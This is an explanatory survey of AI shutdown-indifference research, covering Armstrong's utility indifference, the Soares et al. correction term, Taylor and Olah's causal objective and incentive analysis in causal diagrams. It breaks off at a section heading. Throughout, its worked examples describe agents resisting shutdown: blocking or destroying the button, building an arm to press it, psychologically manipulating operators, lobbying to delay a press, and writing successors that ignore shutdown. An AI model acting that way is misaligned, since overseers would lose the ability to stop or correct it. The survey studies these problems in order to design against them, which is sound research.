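# Causal definitions of shutdown indifference and who supplies the causal graph

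## Background: the shutdown problem, causal graphs and interventions

Some researchers try to make artificial agents indifferent to shutdown, meaning that an agent gains nothing by making it more or less likely that humans switch it off. Causal definitions of shutdown indifference use a causal graph, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. One variable represents the off switch, and the definition requires the agent to ignore any effects its actions have through that variable.

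The idea has gone through several versions, all addressing the same design problem. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace it from utility indifference to causal indifference. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong put forward in 2010, is a scheme of compensating rewards. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, scores the agent in hypothetical worlds where something other than the agent sets the switch. Carey and Everitt class it as a kind of path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen arrows in the causal graph.

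### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Pressing the button sends a signal that stops the agent. Much existing software does not raise this problem. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and cannot interfere with it, so whether it stops depends only on its operators.

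The shutdown problem arises when an agent can take its off switch into account and act to avoid being shut down, for instance by disabling the switch, copying itself to another server or talking the operators out of pressing it. Most tasks go better if the agent is still running, so an agent that picks actions by their results for the task will tend to pick ones that keep it running. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

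Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked this out in a small model. Their agent is a utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent acts once, the humans either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again after seeing what they did. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its ordinary task utility. If somebody does, it gets a fixed reward *c* for shutting down and less for anything else.

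Suppose, for example, that the task is worth 10 if the agent behaves normally and 9 if it first blocks the button, and that blocking cuts the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. If *c* is 5, normal behaviour has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 and blocking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, so the agent blocks. In general, it blocks whenever *c* is lower than *v* − *qχ*/*δ*, where *v* is the value of the task after blocking (9), *χ* is the cost of blocking (1), *q* is the chance of no press under normal behaviour (0.5) and *δ* is the amount by which blocking raises that chance (0.4). With these figures, the threshold is 7.75.

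If the reward *c* is too large, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose an action that sacrifices the same amount of reward as before would raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent. Once *c* exceeds 10.25, the agent does better by taking it. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. When *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent gains from neither kind of manipulation, but only because manipulation sacrifices some reward. As that sacrifice shrinks towards zero, both thresholds approach 10, which is what the agent would have earned with no press. Utility indifference is the attempt to give the agent exactly that amount when the button is pressed, and to keep the amount right as circumstances change.

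Soares and colleagues set out five things that a good utility function should do. In plain words:

1. After a press, it should make shutting down the agent's best option.
2. It should give the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It should give the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It should favour building subagents and successors (other systems that the agent builds or directs, or later versions of itself) only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
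5. In every other respect, it should have the agent get on with its task.

They knew of no function that met all five. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows more generally that, across a broad class of decision problems, no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can satisfy the whole list. It proposes keeping several rewards and ranking them, with safety ahead of the task.

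Soares and colleagues reject one obvious fix, which is to keep the utility function as it is and add a penalty for tampering with the button. An agent that still gains from tampering has an incentive to look for forms of it that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They see little sense in building a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. They want to remove the incentive itself, which is also the aim of every version of indifference.

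Researchers disagree about how often real agents would have the incentive. Thornley proves theorems for a wider class of agents than utility maximisers, and finds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first of these theorems describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that gives weight to human preferences may treat it as evidence. Thorstad also drops the third item on the list, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. These are good objections to the claim that agents would normally resist shutdown, but the design problem remains for any agent that does have the incentive, and the causal definitions were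 made for such agents.

### Observing a variable and setting it

A structural causal model makes it possible to calculate with a causal graph by giving each variable an equation. The equation determines the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and from a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. The model represents uncertainty with a probability distribution over the noise terms. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself.

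An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This removes all the arrows into X from the causal graph. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls such operations "mini-surgeries". Conditioning on X = x instead keeps all the equations and discards the cases in which X has a different value.

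The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot tell when. The deficiency makes her more likely to grab a banana on the way to work and more likely to get a migraine. Each happens on 90 per cent of deficient days and 10 per cent of other days. Bananas do not affect her migraines, so the graph has an arrow from deficiency to banana and another from deficiency to migraine, but none between banana and migraine.

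A colleague who sees Cheryl eating a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 65 per cent, because the banana is a sign of the deficiency. If the colleague instead makes her eat one, the arrow from deficiency to banana is removed. Eating the banana is then no longer evidence of the deficiency, and the chance of a migraine is 26 per cent, the same as on any day. This difference can reverse a decision. If eating a banana has a utility of 1 and a migraine has a utility of −20, conditioning favours abstaining, with expected utilities of about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, while intervening favours eating, with −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining.

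Observing that a shutdown button has been pressed likewise gives evidence about why the humans pressed it; perhaps the agent had just broken something. An intervention that sets the button to "pressed" provides no such evidence and leaves everything before the press unchanged. A rule that scores an agent "given that the button is not pressed" can therefore mean either that we observe the button is not pressed or that we intervene to keep it unpressed.

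### Influence diagrams and the relay example

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph whose nodes are divided into the agent's decisions, its utilities, and everything else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and the rest as circles. One of its examples is a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The program can observe the user's step count but not their physical activity, so a dotted arrow runs from step count to recommendation. Dotted arrows into a decision, called information links, show what the agent can observe before it chooses. A decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule that maps its observations to actions.

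A simple diagram of a shutdown mechanism has six nodes.

| Node | Kind | Values | Arrows into it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | decision | whatever the agent does | nothing |
| Button | other | pressed, not pressed | action |
| Relay | other | carries the signal, carries nothing | button |
| Receiver | other | cuts the power, leaves it on | relay |
| Agent's state | other | running, stopped | receiver |
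| Utility | utility | a number | action, agent's state |

The action has an arrow to the button because the agent's behavior affects whether the humans press it. The agent might plead with them, block them or do the job so badly that they lose patience. The button's noise term covers the humans' other reasons for pressing. The action also has a direct arrow to utility, which represents the work the agent gets done. The agent's state has an arrow to utility because a stopped agent does no more work. No arrows point into the action. If the agent could watch the humans before acting, the diagram would need an information link from what it sees to the action.

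This agent decides only once. After a press, the hardware carries out the shutdown whether or not the agent would have complied. Soares and colleagues let their agent choose whether to shut down after it has seen the press. Carey and Everitt also include a second decision, between the human's request and the shutdown. Carey and Everitt treat the request and the shutdown as separate variables so that they can describe an agent that can't fully shut down because it has built subagents that keep running. In the diagram above, the relay and the receiver connect the press to the shutdown in place of a second decision.

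A coarser diagram could leave out the wiring and run one arrow from the button to the agent's state. This would not be wrong, since one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to the set of variables in the model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But the coarser diagram cannot represent a broken relay, and intervening on the button does not change that. Pearl discusses the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". A critic had suggested that a world in which someone had disconnected the switch is more like the actual world than one at war, which would make the sentence false. The sentence is true on the structural account, because do(button = pressed) changes only the button's equation, so the switch stays connected. Setting a shutdown button by intervention likewise leaves the wiring as the model specifies it.

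### Instrumental control incentives

A causal diagram can be used to work out which variables an agent stands to gain by influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive for an agent with a single decision D and utility U. Let X_d be the value that X would take under do(D = d), and let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual choice still governed everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which the expectation of U(X_d) differs from the expectation of U, given what the agent observes.

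Suppose X is the button and d is the act of barricading it. Then U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if it did its ordinary work while the button behaved as if the agent had barricaded it. If this utility differs from the agent's actual expected utility, the agent can affect its utility through the button.

The definition requires that the agent be able to influence X, not just that it would benefit if X changed. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains this requirement by contrast with an older concept, which counted every variable that would be useful to control. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

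The equations are often unknown, but the arrows alone give a partial answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node. If no path leads from D to X, then X_d equals X for every d. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, they show how to choose equations that produce the incentive.

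In the relay diagram, one path runs from the action through the button, relay, receiver and agent's state to utility. The criterion therefore permits an incentive over each of the four variables in between. If the arrow from action to button is deleted, the criterion permits none of these incentives, but the direct arrow from action to utility still gives the agent a reason to do its work. In essence, the causal definitions of indifference delete the arrow from action to button.

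Changing the objective can have the same effect. If utility no longer depends on whether the agent is running, the path loses its last arrow and all four incentives disappear. Everitt and colleagues make this kind of change to a system that recommends posts. If the system is scored on clicks, it has an incentive to influence the user's opinions, since a more emotional user may click more predictably. If it is scored instead on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, it has no such incentive, provided that the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the system had any influence.

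If the agent can also tamper with the wiring, the graph needs an arrow from action to relay. With the arrow from action to button still deleted, the agent has no incentive to influence the button. But the graph no longer rules out an incentive to influence the relay, the receiver or the agent's state, because a new path runs through them to utility. This is true even though the objective and the treatment of the button are unchanged. A finding of "no incentive" therefore applies to a particular objective and graph, and may not hold if either changes.

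Even if the graph is correct, a path shows only that an incentive is possible for some choice of equations, not that it exists in the case at hand or how strong it is. If there is no path, the agent has no incentive over the variable but can still affect it. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may change the variable as a side effect. For example, an agent with no incentive over its shutdown button could still knock it off the wall while moving furniture.

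They also say that anyone who uses these criteria must know the causal relationships. They consider this requirement less severe than it looks, because many arrows follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. That is fair for the arrows into utility, which the designers write themselves. It is much less clear for an arrow from action to relay, which depends on what the agent finds it can do. Passive data will not always identify the right graph either. The chain X → Y → Z can produce the same pattern of dependence as the reversed chain, or as a graph in which Y causes both X and Z, and telling them apart takes experiments or further assumptions.

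A definition of shutdown indifference that removes an arrow from a causal graph requires someone or something to supply the graph. The designers or an outside analyst may have drawn it, or training may have produced something like a graph inside the agent, which the agent then acts on. Which graph does the definition use, and is the agent still indifferent if its own graph has an arrow that the designers' graph lacks?

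## 2010 to 2016: from compensating payments to interventions on the button

### Armstrong's compensated utility

Stuart Armstrong's original proposal, *Utility indifference* (2010), concerns an AI whose makers do not fully know its motives. A person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns on humanity. An AI that knows this has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggests changing the AI's utility function so that it values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. The AI might still turn on humanity, but it would then probably leave the explosives alone, because interfering with them would add steps that could fail.

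Armstrong's forum version of the proposal, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, gives a numerical example. If the AI tries to take over while ignoring the person at the button, it fails 1 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the explosives. If it also takes control of the person, the failure rate rises to 2 per cent. Once an explosion is worth as much to the AI as a successful takeover, ignoring the person is always the better plan, so the person can still set off the explosives.

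The indifference attaches to a chance event X that sits between the detonator and the explosives. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement. The detonator triggers the measurement, and the explosives go off if X = 1 but not if X = 0. The designers make X = 1 almost certain. To define the new utility function, Armstrong groups possible worlds by their history up to the measurement. For each history, let U₁ be the utility that the AI expects if X = 1, under its original function u, and let U₀ be what it expects if X = 0. The new function v equals u wherever X = 0. Where X = 1,

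v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The subtraction cancels the utility the AI would have expected from the explosion, and the addition replaces it with the utility it would have expected without one, so the AI expects U₀ either way. Armstrong proves that the probability of X = 1 then doesn't affect any decision the AI makes before the measurement.

Each history needs its own correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in an earlier version that used a single correction for all worlds. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. A single correction raises both X = 1 worlds to 1, the average of 2 and 0. If the AI then learns something that rules out the worthless X = 0 world and one of the X = 1 worlds, the remaining worlds are worth 2 and 1, so it prefers X = 0. If each X = 1 world instead gets the value of the X = 0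 world with the same history, the X = 1 worlds are worth 2 and 0 after correction. Nothing the AI can learn before the measurement will then make it prefer one value of X to the other.

A reader of the forum version objected that an indifferent agent could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. The reader reasoned that if survival implies having won, the compensation for dying should equal the value of winning. Armstrong replied that the agent can at most trigger the measurement after it has lost, and by then it has lost whether X is 1 or 0. In causal terms, no arrow runs from the agent's actions or the lottery to the result of the measurement. Learning that X = 0 therefore gives no information about anything earlier, and conditioning on X = 0 gives the same expectations as setting X to 0 by intervention.

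Armstrong accepted that the agent still acts as if X will certainly be 0, even though it will almost certainly be 1. If someone promises the agent a reward for X = 0, the reward counts in full even in worlds where X = 1, while a loss that occurs only in worlds where X = 1 cancels out. The agent would therefore bet everything it owned on X = 0 at terrible odds. Soares and colleagues likewise object that Armstrong's agent takes bad gambles because it acts on false beliefs.

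Armstrong also considers who should sort the possible worlds by history. Humans are unlikely to manage it, and the AI would be much better at it, but Armstrong calls delegating the task to the AI potentially dangerous because the AI would be improving both itself and its view of the world. A partial safeguard is that even a coarse sorting produces indifference between the groups it distinguishes. The AI can refine the sorting later without undoing the earlier results, so humans with a cruder version of the utility function could check that the indifference still holds.

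### The correction term of 2015

Soares and colleagues drop the quantum event and make the agent indifferent to the button press itself. This change matters because the agent, like many other things in the world, can influence whether humans press the button.

In their model of an agent that acts, observes and acts again, let a₁ be the first action, o the observation and a₂ the second action. The designers supply a list, called Press, of the observations that count as a press of the button. They also supply two utility functions, U_N for normal operation and U_S for shutting down. The agent's combined utility is

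U = U_N, if o is not in Press;

U = U_S + f(a₁), if o is in Press.

The correction term f(a₁) makes up the difference between the two cases:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the normal utility the agent expects after doing a₁, given that it observes no press. As in Armstrong's scheme, one part of the correction adds the utility the agent would have received without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The other part subtracts the utility it would have received from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

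To calculate f, we need to know what the agent will do at the second step. We can work this out in every case without knowing f, even though the agent's choice depends on U and U contains f, because f depends only on the first action. By the time the agent chooses a₂ after a press, f(a₁) adds the same constant to every option, so the agent picks whichever a₂ gives the highest U_S. After no press, f does not appear at all.

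In the first section's example, a fixed shutdown reward of 5 made blocking the button the better choice. With the correction, if the agent shuts down, it gets an extra 5 after normal behaviour and an extra 4 after blocking. Normal behaviour is then worth 10 and blocking is worth 9, whether or not the button is pressed. The agent therefore does not block the button, however much blocking would lower the chance of a press.

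Soares and colleagues prove this in general. Their Theorem 3 establishes that after a press the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with utility function U_S would, so it does shut down. For the first action, they observe that the correction makes the expectation of U the same given a press as given no press. The overall expectation must then be that same number:

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

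It follows directly that, of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected normal utility given no press (Theorem 4). It will not give up any of that utility to change the probability of a press. Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. At the first step, the agent acts exactly like a normal agent that believes nobody will press the button, and if nobody does, it continues to act as a normal agent.

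In a longer problem, the correction f needs a separate value for every partial history of actions and observations, because events can change how much the agent would gain or lose from shutdown. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose than before, and an agent whose prospects collapse might want the button pressed. The agent calculates the values of f from its own expectations, which no designer could write down in advance.

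### Successors that ignore the button

The same theorem shows why the agent will not give up anything to keep its successors shutdownable. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button would take a little extra work.

Suppose the extra work reduces normal utility by 0.01, so that the project is worth 9.99 with obedient machinery and 10 without, and that U_S is 0 if everything halts after a press and −1,000 if the agent stops but the machinery carries on. With obedient machinery, f is 9.99, and the agent gets 9.99 after a press. With disobedient machinery, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press, so it writes the disobedient software. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent makes this choice however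 small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility.

The designers cannot prevent this by making the penalty in U_S harsher, because f adds back whatever the penalty subtracts. The behaviour follows from the purpose of the correction, which is to make the agent act like a true U_N-maximiser that expects no press, and such an agent would also skip the extra work. The requirement to get on with the task "in every other respect" therefore conflicts with the requirement to build only obedient successors. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They do not want this goal to override everything else, since the agent might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

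Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, finds a related weakness in a simpler version of utility indifference, while studying agents that learn what humans value. In this version, an agent that has reached a state where humans can shut it down receives as much utility for shutting down as it would then expect from continuing. This makes it indifferent to shutdown in that state, but gives it no reason to enter the state. If avoiding the state would leave the agent slightly worse off, it enters and accepts shutdown. If avoiding it brings a slight gain, perhaps because the agent can use the button's hardware for something else, the agent avoids it. Carey points out that the agent can also avoid the state by removing its own means of shutting down.

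### The coin and the arm

By Theorem 4, the agent will not give up utility to make a press more or less likely, but it can still have reason to manipulate the button because it cares about which events coincide with a press. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss in which normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch or build a tiny arm that presses the button on tails.

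If the agent watches, heads and tails are equally likely given no press because the humans ignore the coin, so E[U_N | no press; watch] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the chance of heads given no press is 1 and E[U_N | no press; arm] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent collects compensation of 10 for what it "would have earned" without a press.

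Building the arm adds an arrow from the coin to the button, so the absence of a press becomes evidence of heads, even though the coin's odds haven't changed. The mistake is to condition on that evidence. The intervention do(button = not pressed) avoids it by removing the arrow. The chance of heads then stays at one half, and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If there is any penalty for building the arm, the agent prefers to watch.

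By a symmetrical argument, an agent that found an existing arm set to press the button on heads would want to dismantle it. With the arm in place, no press means the coin landed tails, so the expected utility given no press is 0. Without the arm, it is 5. These incentives become dangerous when people take the place of the arm. An agent that expects humans to shut it down when it gets what it regards as very good news has a reason to change the humans. An agent can also commit itself to doing harm whenever things go badly, so that the humans press the button in exactly those cases. It can even take wild gambles, as long as it makes sure that a press follows every outcome except the best.

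Armstrong's original scheme escapes this because nothing has an arrow into the quantum measurement. Soares and colleagues lost that protection when they conditioned on the press itself. They compare their agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as a policy of "managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and leave the details to future work. They expect the problem with successors to be harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it.

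### Taylor and Olah's objective

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) gives one precise version of this kind of counterfactual reasoning. Chris Olah had the idea and Jessica Taylor helped to formalise it. The paper starts from a more general problem than shutdown. For instance, an AI might maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect its actions have through the source code of the program that issues the reward, so that it has no incentive to rewrite the code.

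Let A be the agent's action, B the channel to ignore (here the button) and C the outcome. The agent may randomise, so it chooses a probability distribution over actions. Taylor and Olah score a candidate distribution d′ against a distribution d:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ∼ d, A′ ∼ d′, B ∼ P(B | do(A)) and C ∼ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The calculation uses two separate draws of the action. A, drawn from d, determines only whether the button is pressed, while A′, drawn from the candidate d′, determines everything else. The outcome C results from setting the action to A′ and the button to the value that A produced, both by intervention. Changing d′ cannot change whether the button is pressed, because that depends only on A.

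If d could be any distribution, the chance of a press might have little to do with what the agent really does. Taylor and Olah therefore require d to be a best response to itself, calling d optimal if no d′ makes v_d(d′) higher than v_d(d). The agent then could not do better by changing its behaviour while the chance of a press stayed at the level its real behaviour produces. This has the structure of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a d exists as long as the agent may randomise.

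A game with four actions illustrates the objective. Utility is the number of paperclips made if the button is not pressed, and it rewards shutting down if the button is pressed.

| Action | Leads to a press? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

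An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button, because doing so earns 9, while pressing it earns 5 and the other two actions earn nothing.

Let p be the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a button press. Under Taylor and Olah's objective, with p held fixed, shutting down at once scores 10p, pressing the button scores 5p, making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p), and destroying the button scores 9(1 − p). If p were 0, the agent would do best to make 10 paperclips, but that leads to a press, so p would be 1. If p were 1, it would do best to shut down at once, and then p would be 0. So p must lie strictly between 0 and 1, where shutting down scores higher than pressing the button and making 10 paperclips scores higher than destroying it. The agent must therefore mix shutting down and making paperclips, which it will do only if they score the same. This requires 10p = 10(1 − p), so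 p = 1/2. Of the two actions, only making paperclips leads to a press, so the agent does each half the time.

The agent neither presses the button nor destroys it, as intended, but its behaviour is otherwise odd. It scores 5, yet its real utility is always 0, because the humans in this game press the button when it makes paperclips and don't when it shuts down. The agent has to randomise because the chance of a press depends on its action. If it didn't, the agent would simply choose the best action for that chance.

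### The ten-step game

Taylor and Olah also tried a longer game. At each of ten steps, the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. The humans press the button at step 8 if the agent has made eight paperclips by then and the button still works. The agent can see whether they have pressed it. Utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if it is.

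The post proposed that the agent stop after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half. With a press probability of 1/2, this scores 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5. A commenter pointed out that the agent could do better by looking at the button. It could make eight paperclips, then stop if it saw a press and make two more if it did not. This scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the proposed mixture is not a best response to itself.

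The discussion then arrived at a corrected solution. Pressing or destroying the button wastes a step, so the remaining policies differ only in the number of paperclips n that the agent plans to make. The agent stops early if it sees a press. Let p be the chance of a press at step 8. A plan with n between 0 and 8 scores n(1 − p) + (10 − n)p, which is 10p for n = 0. An agent that plans ten paperclips makes all ten if there is no press and spends the last two steps shut down if there is one, so it scores 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. Planning zero paperclips and planning ten score the same when 18p = 10, which gives p = 5/9.

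Planning ten paperclips leads to a press and planning none does not. The agent must therefore plan ten with probability 5/9 and none with probability 4/9, which scores 50/9, or about 5.56. The other plans do worse when p = 5/9. Nine paperclips score 9(1 − p) + 2p = 46/9, and every plan from one to eight scores n/9 less than 50/9. If p were lower than 5/9, the agent would always plan ten and p would be 1. If p were higher, the agent would always plan none and p would be 0.

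This agent's real expected utility is 10/9. It earns 2 in the five cases out of nine where it works and the humans stop it, and nothing in the other four. Destroying the button at the first step would have earned 9. The agent is a mixed success as a shutdown design, because it leaves the button alone and stops when it sees a press, but in those four cases it does no work even though nobody has asked it to stop.

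### Warning signs of a press

Another commenter objected that such an agent ignores signs that a press is coming. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a staple or a paperclip. The humans then press the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. (The commenter used letters for the two values; any unequal pair has the same effect.) The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 on average.

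The objective was written for a single action, so the commenter extended it to policies in the natural way, by fixing the probability of a press at 1/2 and having an intervention set the button independently of everything else. Always making paperclips then scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Following the coin scores only 1.25, because the agent can no longer predict the button from the coin and makes the wrong object half the time. The agent therefore always makes paperclips, and its actual payoff is 1.5. In a more serious case, an agent that saw its operators becoming alarmed would have no reason to start winding down safely before they reached the button.

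Someone replied that the objective was supposed to do this. The coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers wanted the agent to ignore effects that pass through the button. The objector answered that a good design would also have the agent react to things that accompany a press, without trying to influence whether one happens.

The objector has the stronger argument. The aim was to ignore the effects of the agent's own action, and the coin toss is not one of them. An intervention on the button removes every arrow into it, including the one from the coin, but only the arrow from the agent's action needs to be removed. The path-specific objectives of 2022 allow that kind of selective removal.

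An ordinary agent weighs each state b of the button by P(b | a, e), its probability given the agent's action a and background evidence e. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), Armstrong's response to Taylor and Olah, replaces this with P(b | e). The agent's action can no longer change the weights, but its evidence still can. An agent that had seen the coin land heads would be certain of a press and would make a paperclip.

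P(b | e) is difficult to obtain because whether humans press the button depends on what the agent does, so specifying it without reference to the action requires assuming some background pattern of behaviour. Armstrong's version therefore also involves two distributions over actions, one that the agent optimises and another that stays fixed. Armstrong suspected that the choice of fixed distribution might not be natural and could lead to odd behaviour. A reply to the note gave the example of a fixed distribution made up of random actions, which never provoke a press. The agent will then be confident that no press is coming and will spend no resources on checking the button. Taylor and Olah avoid this by requiring the two distributions to match.

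The same reply welcomed the use of evidence but doubted that the arrangement would last. At any given time, the agent plans as if its current probability of a press were the right one, so it may want to turn itself into an agent that keeps this probability whatever evidence arrives later. Three years later, another reader found that the coin-and-arm problem had returned. The agent can enter a lottery and arrange for a button press if it loses. The weight P(b | e) on "not pressed" stays the same, but given no press, the agent is now sure to have won. Armstrong's change prevents the agent from altering the weights, but the outcome still depends on the button through ordinary conditioning. Taylor and Olah's objective uses do(B) there instead, so it doesn't have this loophole.

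### Bad bets and other ways to shut an agent down

Taylor's follow-up post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, examines what remains wrong when the designers do use an intervention. It imagines a hidden mechanism that, on rare occasions, jams the button or presses it automatically, regardless of what anyone does. The agent cares only about those occasions. In effect, it maximises

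q E[U_N | do(button = not pressed)] + (1 − q) E[U_S | do(button = pressed)],

where q is a weight between 0 and 1. With q close to 1, this is a variant of utility indifference. If 1 − q instead equals the actual chance of a press, worked out as a fixed point, it is Taylor and Olah's objective. Physical force on the button makes no difference on the occasions that count, so the agent has no reason to press the button or to protect it. Until the moment when a press is possible, it will gather resources and put off important decisions, because it will soon find out which of the two utility functions to pursue.

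One remaining problem is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the worlds it cares about, the state of the button is unrelated to whether humans want to press it or are pushing on it, so the agent will take a bet that makes sense only on that assumption. Armstrong's 2010 agent had a similar weakness.

The other problem arises when people have more than one way to stop an agent. Suppose the humans push the button, find it jammed, and turn to bombs. The agent gives weight to worlds where the button has jammed, and in those worlds the bombs would interfere with its task. It therefore prefers policies that keep the humans from using them, such as by manipulating the humans psychologically. The post considers telling the humans never to use bombs when the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic. A reader of Armstrong's forum version had raised much the same worry about the detonator: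 an AI that ignored the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other means of stopping it.

In this case, the intervention cuts the arrows into the button as specified, but leaves intact the path from the agent's action, through the humans' wish to stop the agent, to the bombs. Including the bombs in the channel would close that path, if the designers knew about every such path. According to the post, both problems arise because the agent neglects nearly all the worlds that are actually likely. The post leaves open whether any form of indifference can do without the counterfactual.

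### Who supplies the model

In the 2015 construction, the designers write U_N, U_S and the list of observations that count as a button press. The agent supplies the probabilities that the correction term depends on, including its estimate of how likely a press is after each of its actions. The construction needs only conditional expectations, so no one has to draw a causal graph. The coin-and-arm example shows the drawback of doing without one.

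Taylor and Olah's objective also needs someone or something to supply P(B | do(A)), the effect of the agent's actions on the button, and P(C | do(A′), do(B)), the outcome when both the action and the button have been set from outside. Calculating these causal quantities requires a model that specifies what the button is and what depends on it. Taylor and Olah define all of this by hand for their small games, but warn that defining B precisely will be difficult in any practical application.

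Online discussion of the 2015 paper had already produced an example in which the agent's choice depends on that definition. The agent knows that the humans are about to press the button, and someone offers it a deal: give up 1 unit of normal utility now and receive 2 if the button is not pressed. An agent that evaluates normal utility under do(button = not pressed) has to know what "the button" refers to in the deal. If the return depends on whether the humans physically push the button, and the intervention changes only the signal that reaches the agent, the agent still expects them to push, so it expects to lose 1 and refuses. If the return depends on the signal, the agent expects to gain 1, accepts, and loses 1 when the humans press the button. The designers would have to decide whether "the button" means the push or the signal, and the agent would have to use the same definition.

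## 2019 to 2021: utility preservation and planning models written by the designer

Soares and colleagues gave their agent a compensating reward equal to what it could expect to receive given no press, and Taylor and Olah had theirs plan as if an intervention had set the button. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) kept the compensating reward, but had the agent calculate, when somebody presses the button, what it would have received from then on if its original reward function had stayed in place. In 2021, Holtman dropped the compensating reward and wrote a planning model in which a press doesn't stop the agent from acting.

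### The car factory

Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. The public likes petrol cars at first, then decides that their production should stop and presses a button to say so at the end of step 6. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent can also give up one car to lobby the public, which makes the press happen earlier or later.

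The simulator finds the agent's best plan by exhaustive search, with perfect knowledge of the toy world. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay. When one lobbying action could delay the button press by five steps, the agent lobbied every fifth step, so the button was never pressed.

In one set of runs, Holtman removed the incentive by making electric cars worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. But the designers would have to find this balance before starting the agent, so Holtman, like Armstrong, has the agent calculate it.

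### Swapping the reward function

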